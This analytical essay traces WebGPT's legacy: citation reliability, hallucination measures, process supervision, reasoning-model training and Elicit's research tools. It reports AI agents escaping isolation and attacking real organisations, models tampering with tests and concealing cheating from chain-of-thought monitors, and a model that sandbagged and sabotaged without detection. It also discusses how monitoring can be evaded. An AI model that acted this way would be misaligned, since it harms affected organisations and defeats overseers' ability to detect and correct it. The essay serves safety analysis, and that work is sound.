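In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation* (2026), published in August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that had been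 set up wrongly, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent got round internet restrictions during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models.

No known evidence ties any of these incidents to WebGPT. Two of them happened in tests of hacking ability, which companies would need to run even if WebGPT had never existed. But the July attack resembles the Wikipedia scenario that Nakano and colleagues imagined, because the agents seem to have gone outside their task in response to how they would be scored. The September incident happened during training, the stage at which the WebGPT team had asked for more caution.

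Both sides of the 2022 argument can find support here. Isolation failed in July, which fits Hilton and Christiano's view that moderate restrictions do little to contain a capable system. But the companies were relying on those restrictions, so Habryka had good reason to want stronger ones. Christiano hoped that visible failures would teach people something, and this partly happened, since OpenAI paused. But he had expected such failures to do almost no harm, and these harmed real organisations.

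### Whether citations made answers checkable

WebGPT's citations were meant to help paid labelers judge answers during training and to let users check answers afterwards. Schulman's account suggests that they worked fairly well for labelers. They help users only if they support the claims and users look at them.

The citations often don't fully support the claims. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, comparing each statement with its cited source. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support from the cited source, and nearly half of the responses were not fully supported. Newer models may do better. An unsupported statement may still be true, but someone who relies on its citation is wrongly assuming that the source supports it.

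Few people check the sources cited in AI search summaries. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025). People clicked on a source inside the AI summary in only 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They clicked on ordinary search results in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% without. Many of these searches were probably trivial, and people with a serious medical or legal question may be more careful. Still, 1% is so low that most false statements in these summaries must go unchecked.

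Nakano and colleagues feared this when they wrote about overreliance. It also supports the objection that companies adopt the parts of a safety method that customers can see. Citations have become standard in AI search, but accurate citations have spread more slowly, and few users have started reading them. Citations still have some benefit, because journalists and researchers can audit an answer with sources much more easily than one without. Wu and colleagues could conduct their audit only because the models gave references.

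### Hilton's target

In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Hilton set a more demanding test than citations. He imagined a text assistant that expresses uncertainty when it might be wrong, without hedging everything. In ordinary use, 99.9% of its unhedged claims should be free of negligent falsehoods, and 90% of AI researchers with no special knowledge of the system should be unable to make it state one within ten exchanges. He called these numbers indicative. He thought researchers could reach them with a lot of work but no fundamental insight, using better pre-trained models, WebGPT's methods, some form of debate, and training on questions chosen to make the model fail.

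The target is strict, but not unreasonably so. If an answer contains 20 unhedged claims and errors are independent, a system that barely meets the target will state a negligent falsehood in about one in fifty answers.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) allows a rough comparison. OpenAI took prompts typical of real ChatGPT use, let the models browse, and had another model check their factual claims. About 4.5% of the claims made by GPT-5's reasoning version were wrong, compared with 12.7% for o3, an earlier reasoning model. GPT-5's rate is 45 times what Hilton would have allowed. The measures differ, because some of the wrong claims may have been hedged and the model may have had no way to know that others were false. But even if only a tenth of the wrong claims were negligent, the rate would still be more than four times his limit. OpenAI has released stronger models since August 2025,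 so the gap may have narrowed.

Hilton also thought that people outside the alignment community were unlikely to take up negligent falsehoods in particular in the near future. He was right about the term, which never caught on in industry. But industry did take up the broader problem of false statements, as DeepMind's claims about accuracy showed within a few months.

Researchers in industry eventually proposed something close to his idea. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued that models guess because standard tests reward lucky guesses but not admitting uncertainty. They wanted tests to penalise confident errors more heavily than "I don't know". OpenAI illustrated the point with two of its models on a set of hard factual questions. One answered almost every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The other declined to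 answer about half of them, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. Most of the first model's extra errors look like negligent falsehoods, since a model of similar ability avoided them by admitting that it didn't know.

That was more than three years after the forecast, so Hilton was right about the near future. But he had given the focus on negligence as one reason the research would not simply duplicate commercial work, and WebGPT itself didn't have that focus. Its labelers judged whether answers were accurate, coherent and useful, not whether the model could have known better.

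## Process supervision and the rise of reasoning models

In May 2023 OpenAI presented process supervision, which rewards a model for individual steps of its reasoning, as a method that made its models safer and better at mathematics. In September 2024 it released o1-preview, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers and is much better at mathematics as a result. Critics can see this as another safety project that sped up AI, while developers can see it as a safety method that spread because it improved performance. Both views assume that reasoning models are trained with rewards for individual steps, but there is little public evidence that they are.

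### A right answer with a wrong step

Uesato and colleagues published a solution by a model they had trained only on final answers. The problem was to find how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model correctly calculated that he uses six a day. It then wrote that there are two days in a day, multiplied six by two, and gave the correct answer, 12.

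DeepMind's two kinds of label would mark the solution like this:

| Step | Outcome label | Process label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | Correct | Correct |
| There are 2 days in a day, so 6 × 2 = 12 | Correct | Incorrect |
| Final answer: 12 | Correct | Incorrect |

The outcome label depends only on the last line, so a program can assign it by comparing 12 with the answer key. Somebody has to read the working to assign the process label, which records whether the working is sound up to each line. It stays "incorrect" after the first mistake, even if a later line gives a correct number.

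OpenAI later turned such labels into a score for the whole solution. Its process reward model estimates the probability p that each step is correct, and multiplies the estimates:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If the model assigned scores of 0.98, 0.05 and 0.90 to the three lines above, the solution would score about 0.04. An outcome reward model only estimates whether the final answer is right, so it should give this solution a score close to 1.

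### DeepMind's comparison

Uesato and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained at least one wrong step, which they called trace error. For each version of the model, people judged the steps in its solutions to 200 correctly answered problems.

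Each version wrote 96 solutions to every problem. The researchers took the most common answer or, when they used a reward model, gave more weight to solutions it scored highly.

| Training and selection | Wrong final answer | Right answer, wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers, no reward model | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of worked solutions, no reward model | 22.3% | 11.4% |
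| Imitation, outcome reward model selects | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, process reward model selects | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with an outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows support supervising the process. Training on final answers alone gave almost the same accuracy as imitating full solutions, but a much larger share of its correct answers had faulty reasoning, which would not have been visible from the answers alone.

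The last two rows support that case less. A reward model trained on outcomes did as well as one trained on steps, even on trace error, the measure that process supervision was meant to improve. The trace errors show no sign of an advantage for training on steps, but they are too noisy to separate 3.4% from 3.8%, since the figures range from nearly zero to about 7% depending on whether one rater or both had to find a mistake.

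Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason. Their outcome reward model had learned to roughly judge individual steps, although it was trained only to predict whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions at each step agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. The researchers suspected that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer itself.

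They warned against expecting this elsewhere. Bad reasoning in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers indirectly rewards good reasoning. But an assistant rewarded for its users' satisfaction might earn more reward by manipulating them. They advised supervising outcomes where a reliable and complete measure of them exists, and supervising the process where it doesn't. By that rule, school mathematics is among the subjects that least need process supervision.

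Outcome labels also took far less work to produce, because a final answer is one to four tokens long and a full worked solution is hundreds. In addition, people had to mark the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions to train the process reward model.

### OpenAI's larger experiment

Lightman and colleagues moved to MATH, a much harder set of competition-style problems, and collected far more labels. A version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback wrote the solutions. Labelers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They stopped at the first negative step.

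Most solutions contain obvious blunders that teach a reward model nothing new, so the team mainly showed labelers solutions that the current reward model rated highly but whose final answers were wrong. Each of these must have contained a mistake that the reward model had missed. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made each label about as useful as 2.6 ordinary ones. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, and OpenAI released it publicly.

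Lightman and colleagues tested how well reward models could pick a correct solution from 1,860 generated for each of 500 problems. The solution ranked highest by the process reward model had the right final answer 78.2% of the time, against 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The process reward model's lead widened as the number of solutions grew. On 234 questions from science and mathematics exams too recent to be in GPT-4's training data, the corresponding figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%.

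These numbers don't isolate the effect of labelling steps, because the team trained the two reward models on different solutions. The outcome model got about ten times as many, chosen at random, while the process model got solutions selected for being misleading. Having people label everything both ways would have cost too much, so the team used its large process reward model in place of human labelers and trained small reward models on identical solutions. The small models trained on process labels still did better at every amount of data.

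The simulation also included outcome labels from the large reward model, which could fail a solution like Tyrion's for its reasoning. These labels worked noticeably better than checking final answers, so some of the benefit of process supervision came from no longer rewarding lucky answers. The rest presumably came from showing where a solution went wrong. If a ten-step solution fails at step seven, a process label marks the first six steps as correct and the seventh as wrong, while an outcome label marks only the whole solution as wrong.

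Lightman and colleagues thought DeepMind had found no such gap because it had used so few step labels. Judging by their own curves, a small amount of process supervision works about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and process supervision pulls ahead with more data. This explains the difference in accuracy but leaves open what happens when a developer uses step scores to train the model that writes the solutions, which only DeepMind had tried.

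### The negative alignment tax

Lightman and colleagues called process supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, instead of relying on results as a proxy. Since it also produced more correct answers, they concluded that it "incurs a negative alignment tax". They hoped this would lead more developers to adopt it, with "positive alignment side-effects". In its announcement, OpenAI said the tax was negative "at least in the math domain" and that nobody knew how far the results would generalise.

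The experiments tested only the capability half of this claim. They showed that process supervision picks more solutions with right answers, but the safety half rested on argument. A commenter on OpenAI's announcement objected at the time that the results were about getting more capability out of a model and were connected to safety only by analogy. DeepMind's trace error would have been a more relevant measure, though still a modest one, since a system can produce a solution free of mistakes without having good intentions.

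Process supervision improved accuracy, so its alignment tax was negative by that measure, but it cost more than outcome supervision. A program can check the final answers in MATH for almost no money, whereas the step labels required trained workers, whom the team screened and kept re-testing with questions it had already marked. A developer deciding whether to adopt the method would weigh a gain of six percentage points against the cost of labeling and other uses of the money. The general argument that profitable safety methods spread by themselves would therefore hold here only if step labels became cheap or outcome training stopped improving, and outcome training kept improving.

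### How OpenAI trained o1

OpenAI has published very little about o1's training. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) attributed the model's abilities to a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm that taught it to think productively using its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. The system card (OpenAI, 2024) gave a similar description. Neither description makes clear whether the reward came from final answers, judgments of individual steps or a mixture.

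*o1 a technical primer*, an outside reconstruction based on public information, describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to search within its own chain of thought, with no separate search program. It also acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how o1 works. If the reconstruction is right, o1 differs a good deal from the 2023 system of Lightman and colleagues, who improved the model that graded solutions and left the model that generated them unchanged. o1's training would instead have improved the generating model, so that it could detect a mistake and try another approach within a single attempt.

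In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that in mid-2023 a project called RLSlow produced the first results that gave his team confidence it could scale the training of reasoning models. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, thinking about how they would see machines much smarter than people in their lifetimes. The results came within weeks or months of the process supervision paper, but the timing doesn't show whether one project influenced the other or two groups at OpenAI were working on mathematics separately in the same year.

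### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was much more open when it published its R1 model in January 2025. It first trained R1-Zero entirely by reinforcement learning, with no worked examples. A program checked whether the final answer matched the known one or the code passed its tests. It also checked that the model had put its reasoning in the designated place. No reward model judged the steps. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model also began to reason at length and go back to correct itself, though nobody had rewarded either behavior directly.

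The R1 paper lists process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps, among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to decide whether a given step is correct. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labels were too expensive to scale. DeepSeek also found that a model trained against a process reward model ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes, and that retraining the reward model to keep up takes more resources. DeepSeek accepted that process reward models are useful for choosing among finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues had tested them.

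DeepSeek had tried step rewards in earlier work on mathematics and reported some success, so R1 is good evidence that a developer can build a strong reasoning model without process supervision. It is weaker evidence about how OpenAI developed o1, because DeepSeek was working four months after OpenAI had shown that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought was effective. A simple method may be easier to find once someone has shown that the general approach works.

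R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. To fix this, DeepSeek started R1's training with a set of readable examples and added a reward for sticking to one language. It reported that the language reward slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek thus found that making reasoning readable had a small positive alignment tax, rather than a negative one.

### The reward, the data and the people

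Critics claim that process supervision contributed to the boom in reasoning models. It could have done so through its reward method, its data or the people who worked on it.

Nobody has shown that process supervision's reward method carried over to reasoning models. DeepSeek rejected it, and OpenAI hasn't said whether o1 was trained with it. Outsiders can infer only that OpenAI, with 800,000 step labels and a reward model that evaluates reasoning well, would probably have tried using them.

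The data certainly spread. PRM800K was free, so later researchers could train their own step judges on it without hiring labelers. Its test split also became standard. MATH has 5,000 test problems, but OpenAI had put 4,500 of them into its training set, so it could test on only the remaining 500. Anyone who trains on PRM800K has to do the same. Researchers came to call those problems MATH-500, and DeepSeek reported R1's score on them. A shared test makes progress easier to measure and compete over, but reasoning models would probably have arrived just as soon without this one, because there were many other sets of mathematics problems.

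The strongest connection between *Let's Verify Step by Step* and o1 is the people who worked on both. OpenAI's credits for o1 list Hunter Lightman, Vineet Kosaraju, Karl Cobbe and Ilya Sutskever, who all co-wrote the paper, among its foundational contributors. The list also includes Francis Song, who had co-written DeepMind's comparison and whom Lightman and colleagues thanked for his advice. In the summer of 2023, a profile for a talk on OpenAI's forum described Lightman's work as improving "reasoning and reliability" in language models. A team with that aim would want better mathematics for its own sake, so at least part of the effect on capability was intended and not strictly a spillover.

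This still doesn't make safety the cause. In 2021, before OpenAI took up process supervision, Cobbe had led work on training outcome reward models for the same kind of grade-school problems. Without the safety argument, his team would probably have kept improving mathematical reasoning in some other way. The safety rationale may have added money for step labels, more colleagues, and a reason to publish. Based on the public record, I think the work on process supervision gave experience to a group of people who later built o1, but any contribution to the model itself is speculative.

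### Step rewards after R1

Researchers had been trying to make step labels cheaper since 2023. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) described a way to do this without human judges. The basic idea is to stop a solution partway, have a model finish it many times from that point, and count how often it reaches the right answer. If the model succeeds in 12 of 16 attempts after step three but in none after step four, step four probably contains the mistake.

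Such labels save a great deal of money, but they count a step as good if it tends to lead to the right answer, whether or not a person would endorse it. The method resembles process supervision and also helps locate mistakes, but its labels are based on outcomes. It would tend to label Tyrion's second step as good, since every continuation from there is likely to end in 12.

Training against step scores has remained difficult. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) built a judge for problems that combine text and pictures, using about 1.1 million automatically labelled examples. The judge was good at selecting among finished solutions, but the paper reports that using step scores directly as rewards tends to fail. It instead incorporates them into a reward for the whole solution.

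Others have kept working on process supervision because training only on final answers discards a lot of information. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Save the Good Prefix* that outcome training gives no credit to the correct steps in a solution that later fails. They say step scores are often noisy, and aim to credit the correct early steps while penalising the error. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains its judges without ground-truth labels, and one version writes out its reasons before each verdict. Its instruction to the judges is "Let's verify step by step", the title of the earlier paper.

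A rival approach uses programs instead of learned judges. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a process reward model brings back the opacity and the scope for gaming that developers had removed by checking final answers with a program. It proposes using programs to check the steps too, by testing whether each one has the expected form and type of result. This works when a task consists of well-defined operations. It is much less useful for judging whether an argument is fair or whether a plan would be acceptable to the people it affects, the cases for which safety researchers most wanted process supervision.

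Interest in reasoning steps has survived, mostly as a way to get more accuracy from each attempt. Having people judge the reasoning was supposed to make the method safer, but this part has spread least because it is the most expensive.

### Rewarding the reasoning or leaving it alone

In 2023, OpenAI wanted to train models to produce a chain of thought that people endorse. It now considers grading the chain of thought during reinforcement learning one of the clearest risks to its ability to monitor models by reading their reasoning.

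The change began with monitoring the chain of thought, a use that the 2023 work had hardly considered. A reasoning model that is about to cheat often writes that it will, and a second model can read this and flag it. Developers call the reliability of such checks monitorability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example that a model is more monitorable if it states its intention to cheat in its chain of thought than if it leaves this out. When OpenAI announced o1, it said it would not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or users' preferences, because it might later want to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation.

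*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, tested what happens if developers ignore that advice. Its contact author was Bowen Baker, who had also co-written *Let's Verify Step by Step*. The researchers had found that models learned subtler ways to cheat as reinforcement learning scaled up, such as making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. A monitor that read the chain of thought caught much of this. They then added the monitor's verdict to the reward, so that a model lost points for reasoning that revealed cheating. A little of this training helped, but with more, the model kept cheating and stopped writing about it. The paper suggests that developers may have to accept somewhat worse behaviour, which it calls a "monitorability tax", in exchange for reasoning they can still learn from.

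Suppose an honest attempt at a coding task passes the tests 40% of the time, and tampering with the tests always produces a pass. Passing earns one point, and the developers subtract one point whenever the model's written reasoning mentions tampering. Honest work then earns 0.4 points on average, tampering earns nothing if the reasoning mentions it, and tampering earns a full point if the reasoning doesn't. Training will therefore favour tampering without mentioning it.

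The problem comes from combining the two rewards. In process supervision as Ought and DeepMind described it, judgments of the steps replace the reward for the result. Passing the tests would earn no reward by itself, and a judge that recognised the tampering would mark it as a bad step, whatever the model wrote about it. Uesato and colleagues made a version of this argument in 2022, reasoning that a system judged on each action separately has no incentive to corrupt its later feedback, because that feedback doesn't affect the reward for the earlier action.

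The two positions therefore conflict more in practice than in principle. Developers who train a model mainly on outcomes have to choose between grading the chain of thought and keeping it informative. DeepSeek trained this way, and most developers of reasoning models seem to as well. For such models, the 2023 advice to grade the chain of thought is now bad advice. But the original proposal was for a different kind of training, which no leading laboratory is known to use for its main models.

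The judge's criteria also matter. A wrong step in algebra is wrong whatever the model's motives, so a model can earn the reward only by doing better algebra or by fooling the judge. A reward for well-meaning thoughts is easier to earn dishonestly, because the model only has to leave the bad ones out of what it writes. Even in mathematics, as Uesato and colleagues pointed out, the written steps don't necessarily represent the model's computation, most of which happens inside the network. Rewarding reasoning that the judge endorses teaches a model to write such reasoning, but this is safer only to the extent that the model also relies on it.

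Developers could grade the steps a model shows users but not the private reasoning before them. DeepSeek did this for helpfulness, judging only R1's final summary. For harmlessness, however, it judged the whole response, including the reasoning, which goes against the later advice. To teach o1 its safety policies, OpenAI trained the model on examples whose reasoning referred to the policies, then hid the reasoning from the judge during reinforcement learning. Some people found this hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement about leaving the chain of thought alone. It shows that the rule "don't train on the chain of thought" applies more to reinforcement learning than to training in general.

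OpenAI has broken the rule by mistake. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that in some of the training for recent OpenAI models, the automatic graders that helped set the reward could see the chain of thought. OpenAI argued that this had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood mostly agreed with its analysis. That agreement is reassuring about this accident, but the accident also shows how easily a large company can lose track of what its rewards depend on.

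### Reasoning that is getting harder to read

Monitoring models' chains of thought has worked well enough to be worth protecting. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reading a model's reasoning was far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. In mid-2025, Pachocki and several colleagues had already signed a paper calling chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

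That caution proved justified. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledged that the new model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning and said that Astra was better behaved overall. The company still describes preserving monitorability as a core goal, but now also wants ways of auditing a model that don't depend on its chain of thought. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement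 learning run.

Process supervision and monitoring both depend on models reasoning in words, which future models may not do. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) covered the reaction to news that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of their work without writing it down. The experts Fortune interviewed feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could not read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think that Astra's own reasoning had become harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard, since other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

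## Elicit and the market for AI research assistants

DeepMind and OpenAI tested process supervision on mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Ought wanted to use it on questions whose answers nobody can check for years, such as whether a policy will work, and built Elicit to show that this could succeed. But a tool that helps people reason also helps people who build AI, so it isn't obvious that Elicit did more for good judgment than for AI development.

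### Questions with slow answers

AI improves fastest at tasks that give quick feedback. Developers can measure the same day whether a system keeps people watching videos, and within minutes whether a short conversation persuaded someone. The long-term consequences of a vaccine may take decades to appear, so there is almost nothing to train on. Ought therefore worried that AI would get good at persuasion, or at designing toxic molecules, well before it was much help with policy, long-range forecasting or AI safety research.

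People sometimes trust work before seeing its results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood the plan and the parts, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold. Ought hoped people could trust AI's help with long tasks in the same way, by demonstrating and judging each step.

Ought also saw that end-to-end training, in which a developer trains all of a system's parts together on the final result, might defeat this plan. Such training can almost always improve a system's score on a single measure, but the parts adapt to one another and soon can't be understood separately. This had already happened in computer vision and language processing, and Ought expected strong pressure for it to happen elsewhere. It hoped to have good step-based systems ready so that people could switch to them for the most important uses if early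 advanced AI caused trouble.

One commenter on Ought's argument thought it might be better to use scarce human supervision to specify the desired outcome than to improve complicated processes. That is good advice when developers can observe the outcome soon enough to train on it, but it doesn't help much with a forecast for 2050.

Elicit started as a tool for forecasters. Ought found that poor research held back many forecasts, so it began building for researchers instead. About 30% of the researchers signing up said they most needed help with literature review. Medicine also had an established procedure for this, the systematic review, in which reviewers fix their criteria in advance and try to find every relevant study.

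### What Ought said about speeding up AI

A reader of Stuhlmüller's summary of the plan asked whether Elicit would speed up AI capabilities research more than safety research. Ought replied that it expected Elicit to reduce overall risk, even if it made a "non-zero contribution to ML capabilities". Ought argued that if Elicit was useful enough to make a large difference to AI developers, it should also be very useful in other fields, including AI safety. Ought promised to favour safety researchers, though it admitted that it was "not doing this very well today". It also said it would monitor how people used Elicit and change its plans if the harms outweighed the benefits.

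Even a tool that speeds up AI development and safety research equally can leave less time to make AI safe. The little evidence from early users suggests that Elicit helped AI development more, although Ought could have argued that reading is a smaller part of AI development than of medicine, because AI developers usually find out whether an idea works by running it. A commenter on *Elicit*, the plan Ought published in 2022, found the tool far more useful for general machine learning than for alignment. Much alignment research appears on two online forums, which Elicit didn't seem to search, whereas its database of academic papers covered machine learning. This was one person's experience, but anyone searching for the same material would have had the same problem.

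Ought wanted other developers to copy its method. In Ought's *AMA*, a question-and-answer session in August 2022, its staff hoped that others would adopt the approach because it was in their interest, "not because it's safe". Ought's *AI safety needs great product builders* (2022) made a similar case for turning safety ideas into real systems. If rivals had copied Elicit's inspectable steps, that would have been an intended result rather than a spillover.

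### How Elicit divided a question

By 2022 Elicit's literature review consisted of about ten subtasks. The main ones were these:

| Step | What Elicit did | What a user could check |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Ranked papers by how likely they were to answer the question, even if they shared no keywords with it | Whether the listed papers were relevant, but not easily which ones were missing |
| Screening | Identified randomised trials, systematic reviews and other types of study | Each label against the paper |
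| Extraction | Picked out the population, treatment, outcome and other details | Each entry against the paper |
| Summary | Wrote one sentence on how each abstract answered the question | The sentence against the abstract |

Ought also planned to let users control the process. If a user asked how caffeine affects longevity, Elicit might propose finding the 1,000 most relevant papers, keeping those published after 2015, selecting the randomised trials, and dropping any that weren't in humans or had fewer than 100 participants. The user could change the date or minimum size beforehand and inspect any step afterwards.

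A single step could be divided further. To decide whether a study was double-blind, Elicit might check separately whether the participants and the researchers knew who was getting the treatment. An even smaller step might be to check whether a particular paragraph mentions a placebo. A small model can do that and highlight the relevant words, which a person can verify in seconds.

Users needed to check the summaries because they were often wrong. GPT-3 sometimes made things up even when given the whole abstract. Ought fine-tuned it on examples, which made the summaries more relevant but at first made fabrications more common. Better data eventually brought misrepresentations down to about 10%, which Ought called "obviously still unacceptable". At that rate, a list of 20 summaries contains two errors on average, and if errors are independent, only about one list in eight has none.

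### The company and its competitors

In September 2023 Ought sold its intellectual property to Elicit, a new public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), and most of Ought's staff moved there (Ought 2023). Ought's independent board, Evans, Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, made the decision partly so that Elicit could raise money. Elicit first raised $9 million, and later another $22 million at a valuation of $100 million.

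A year before the sale, Ought said it would probably find it harder as a for-profit company to balance research against what users wanted. Even so, much of the original design has survived. Elicit attaches a source to each sentence and lets users change which papers a report covers. For systematic reviews, it records a reason and a supporting quotation for each screening decision. Ought had planned for users to automate their own research workflows by 2024, and teams can now save and reuse these workflows (Mohanty and Annamalai, 2026, *AI-powered research is now multiplayer*).

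Elicit has also moved towards automating the whole research process. Its research agent gathers evidence from papers, public data and a customer's own documents, and produces finished reports, figures and slides. Users can still check the report's citations, but judging each decision the agent made is much harder.

General-purpose assistants now offer much the same service as Elicit. Quick Online Tips' *8 Best AI Tools for Research (Free, With Real Sources)* (2026) lists Elicit alongside deep research modes in ChatGPT and Gemini and a paid research mode in Claude. Most users of these assistants already have them open for other reasons, so it is hard for a specialist tool to compete for casual questions.

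Publishers have also entered the market. Elsevier launched LeapSpace in January 2026, and its writing coach divides a draft into claims, compares each with the literature and marks it as supported, mixed or contradicted, according to R&D World's *Elsevier expands LeapSpace with writing coach and Claim Radar* (2026). This is close to what Ought wanted, but there is no sign that Elsevier got the idea from Elicit, and checking claims one at a time is a fairly obvious service for a publisher with millions of papers.

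### How well the steps work

Systematic reviews provide a good test because reviewers try to find every relevant study and publish the list. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) used four completed reviews, on vaping, physical activity, fertility treatment and breast reconstruction. In February and March 2025, the researchers entered the same questions into Elicit's paid review mode. It selected the 500 papers it rated most relevant to each question and screened them against criteria that the researchers had adjusted to match the original review.

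On average, Elicit's final lists contained 39.5% of the relevant studies, compared with 94.5% for the original reviews' searches. Elicit also found 11 eligible studies that the original reviews had missed.

Lau and Golder counted 125 studies that the original reviews included and Elicit did not. Nearly three-quarters of them, 91, never got into Elicit's 500 papers, although 76 of those were in the database it searches. Elicit's screening removed the other 34. Users can see why screening rejected a paper, because Elicit shows a column for every criterion, and they can overrule the decision. For example, one paper met all the criteria but scored 4.8 when the cut-off required more than 4.8. But users can't see why a paper never got into the 500, and Lau and Golder considered that stage less transparent and less reproducible than an ordinary database search.

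Lau and Golder also credited Elicit with high precision, but they compared its results after screening with the original reviewers' results before screening. They found that 41.8% of the papers on Elicit's final lists were relevant, compared with an average of 7.55% of the records the reviewers had to screen. Before screening, only about 6% of Elicit's 2,000 papers were relevant, so its search was not more precise.

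Elicit now reports that it keeps 97% of relevant papers when screening abstracts and 99.5% when screening full texts. These figures don't measure how many relevant papers its search finds. *Evaluating AI-assisted systematic literature review* (2026), a conference abstract, also reports strong retrieval results, but its full-text screening figures match Elicit's so closely that both probably come from the same evaluation. Elicit's website says the tool can automate screening and extraction but only partly supports search.

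Elicit does better at extracting facts from papers it already has. *Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi-automated second reviewer* compared it with human reviewers on 602 data points from 43 studies of skin conditions. Elicit was right 81.4% of the time and the humans 86.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Whenever the two agreed, they were right. A team could therefore check only the answers on which they disagree. Given these error rates, those must be between about a fifth and a third of the total.

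Elicit extracts some kinds of information much more completely than others. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on seven kinds of information from 20 randomised trials. Elicit's answer was wrong or differed from the reviewers' in 4.3% of cases, but it left out something important in 45.7%. It described the study design more fully than the reviewers in all 20 trials, while its answers on the effects of the treatment, usually what readers most want to know, were incomplete in 19. Elicit couldn't read figures at the time, and the company has since added features for extracting data from tables.

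General-purpose products have similar strengths and weaknesses. *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* tested ChatGPT on a question about dental implants. ChatGPT found 11 of the 23 relevant papers in 19 minutes, while two human reviewers took 13 and 15 hours. Two other papers on its list were irrelevant or didn't exist. The questions and databases differed from Lau and Golder's, so the results don't show which product is better. Neither product found enough studies to replace a proper search.

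It is also unclear how much time these tools save once users have checked the results. Elicit advertises time savings of up to 80% on systematic reviews. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, a collection of research on such tools, concludes that writing prompts and checking the output can use up the time saved, and that repeating a search in Elicit can give different results.

Some reviewers use Elicit for the steps of a review but not for its automatic conclusions. *Barriers and facilitators to initiating and adhering to harm reduction services*, a review of services for people who inject drugs, used Elicit to extract data, all of which a person then checked. *Patient-Reported Outcome Measures in Adults with Type 2 Diabetes* used Elicit's review workflow, but the team wrote their own report instead of using the one it could generate. Ought wanted people to use Elicit this way, and these reviews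 are good evidence that inspectable steps have practical value. However, these researchers have professional reasons to be careful, and people who just want a quick answer may behave very differently.

### Who benefits

No published study seems to have measured whether AI researchers gain more from these tools than policy or safety researchers do. The companies publish user numbers but don't break them down by field.

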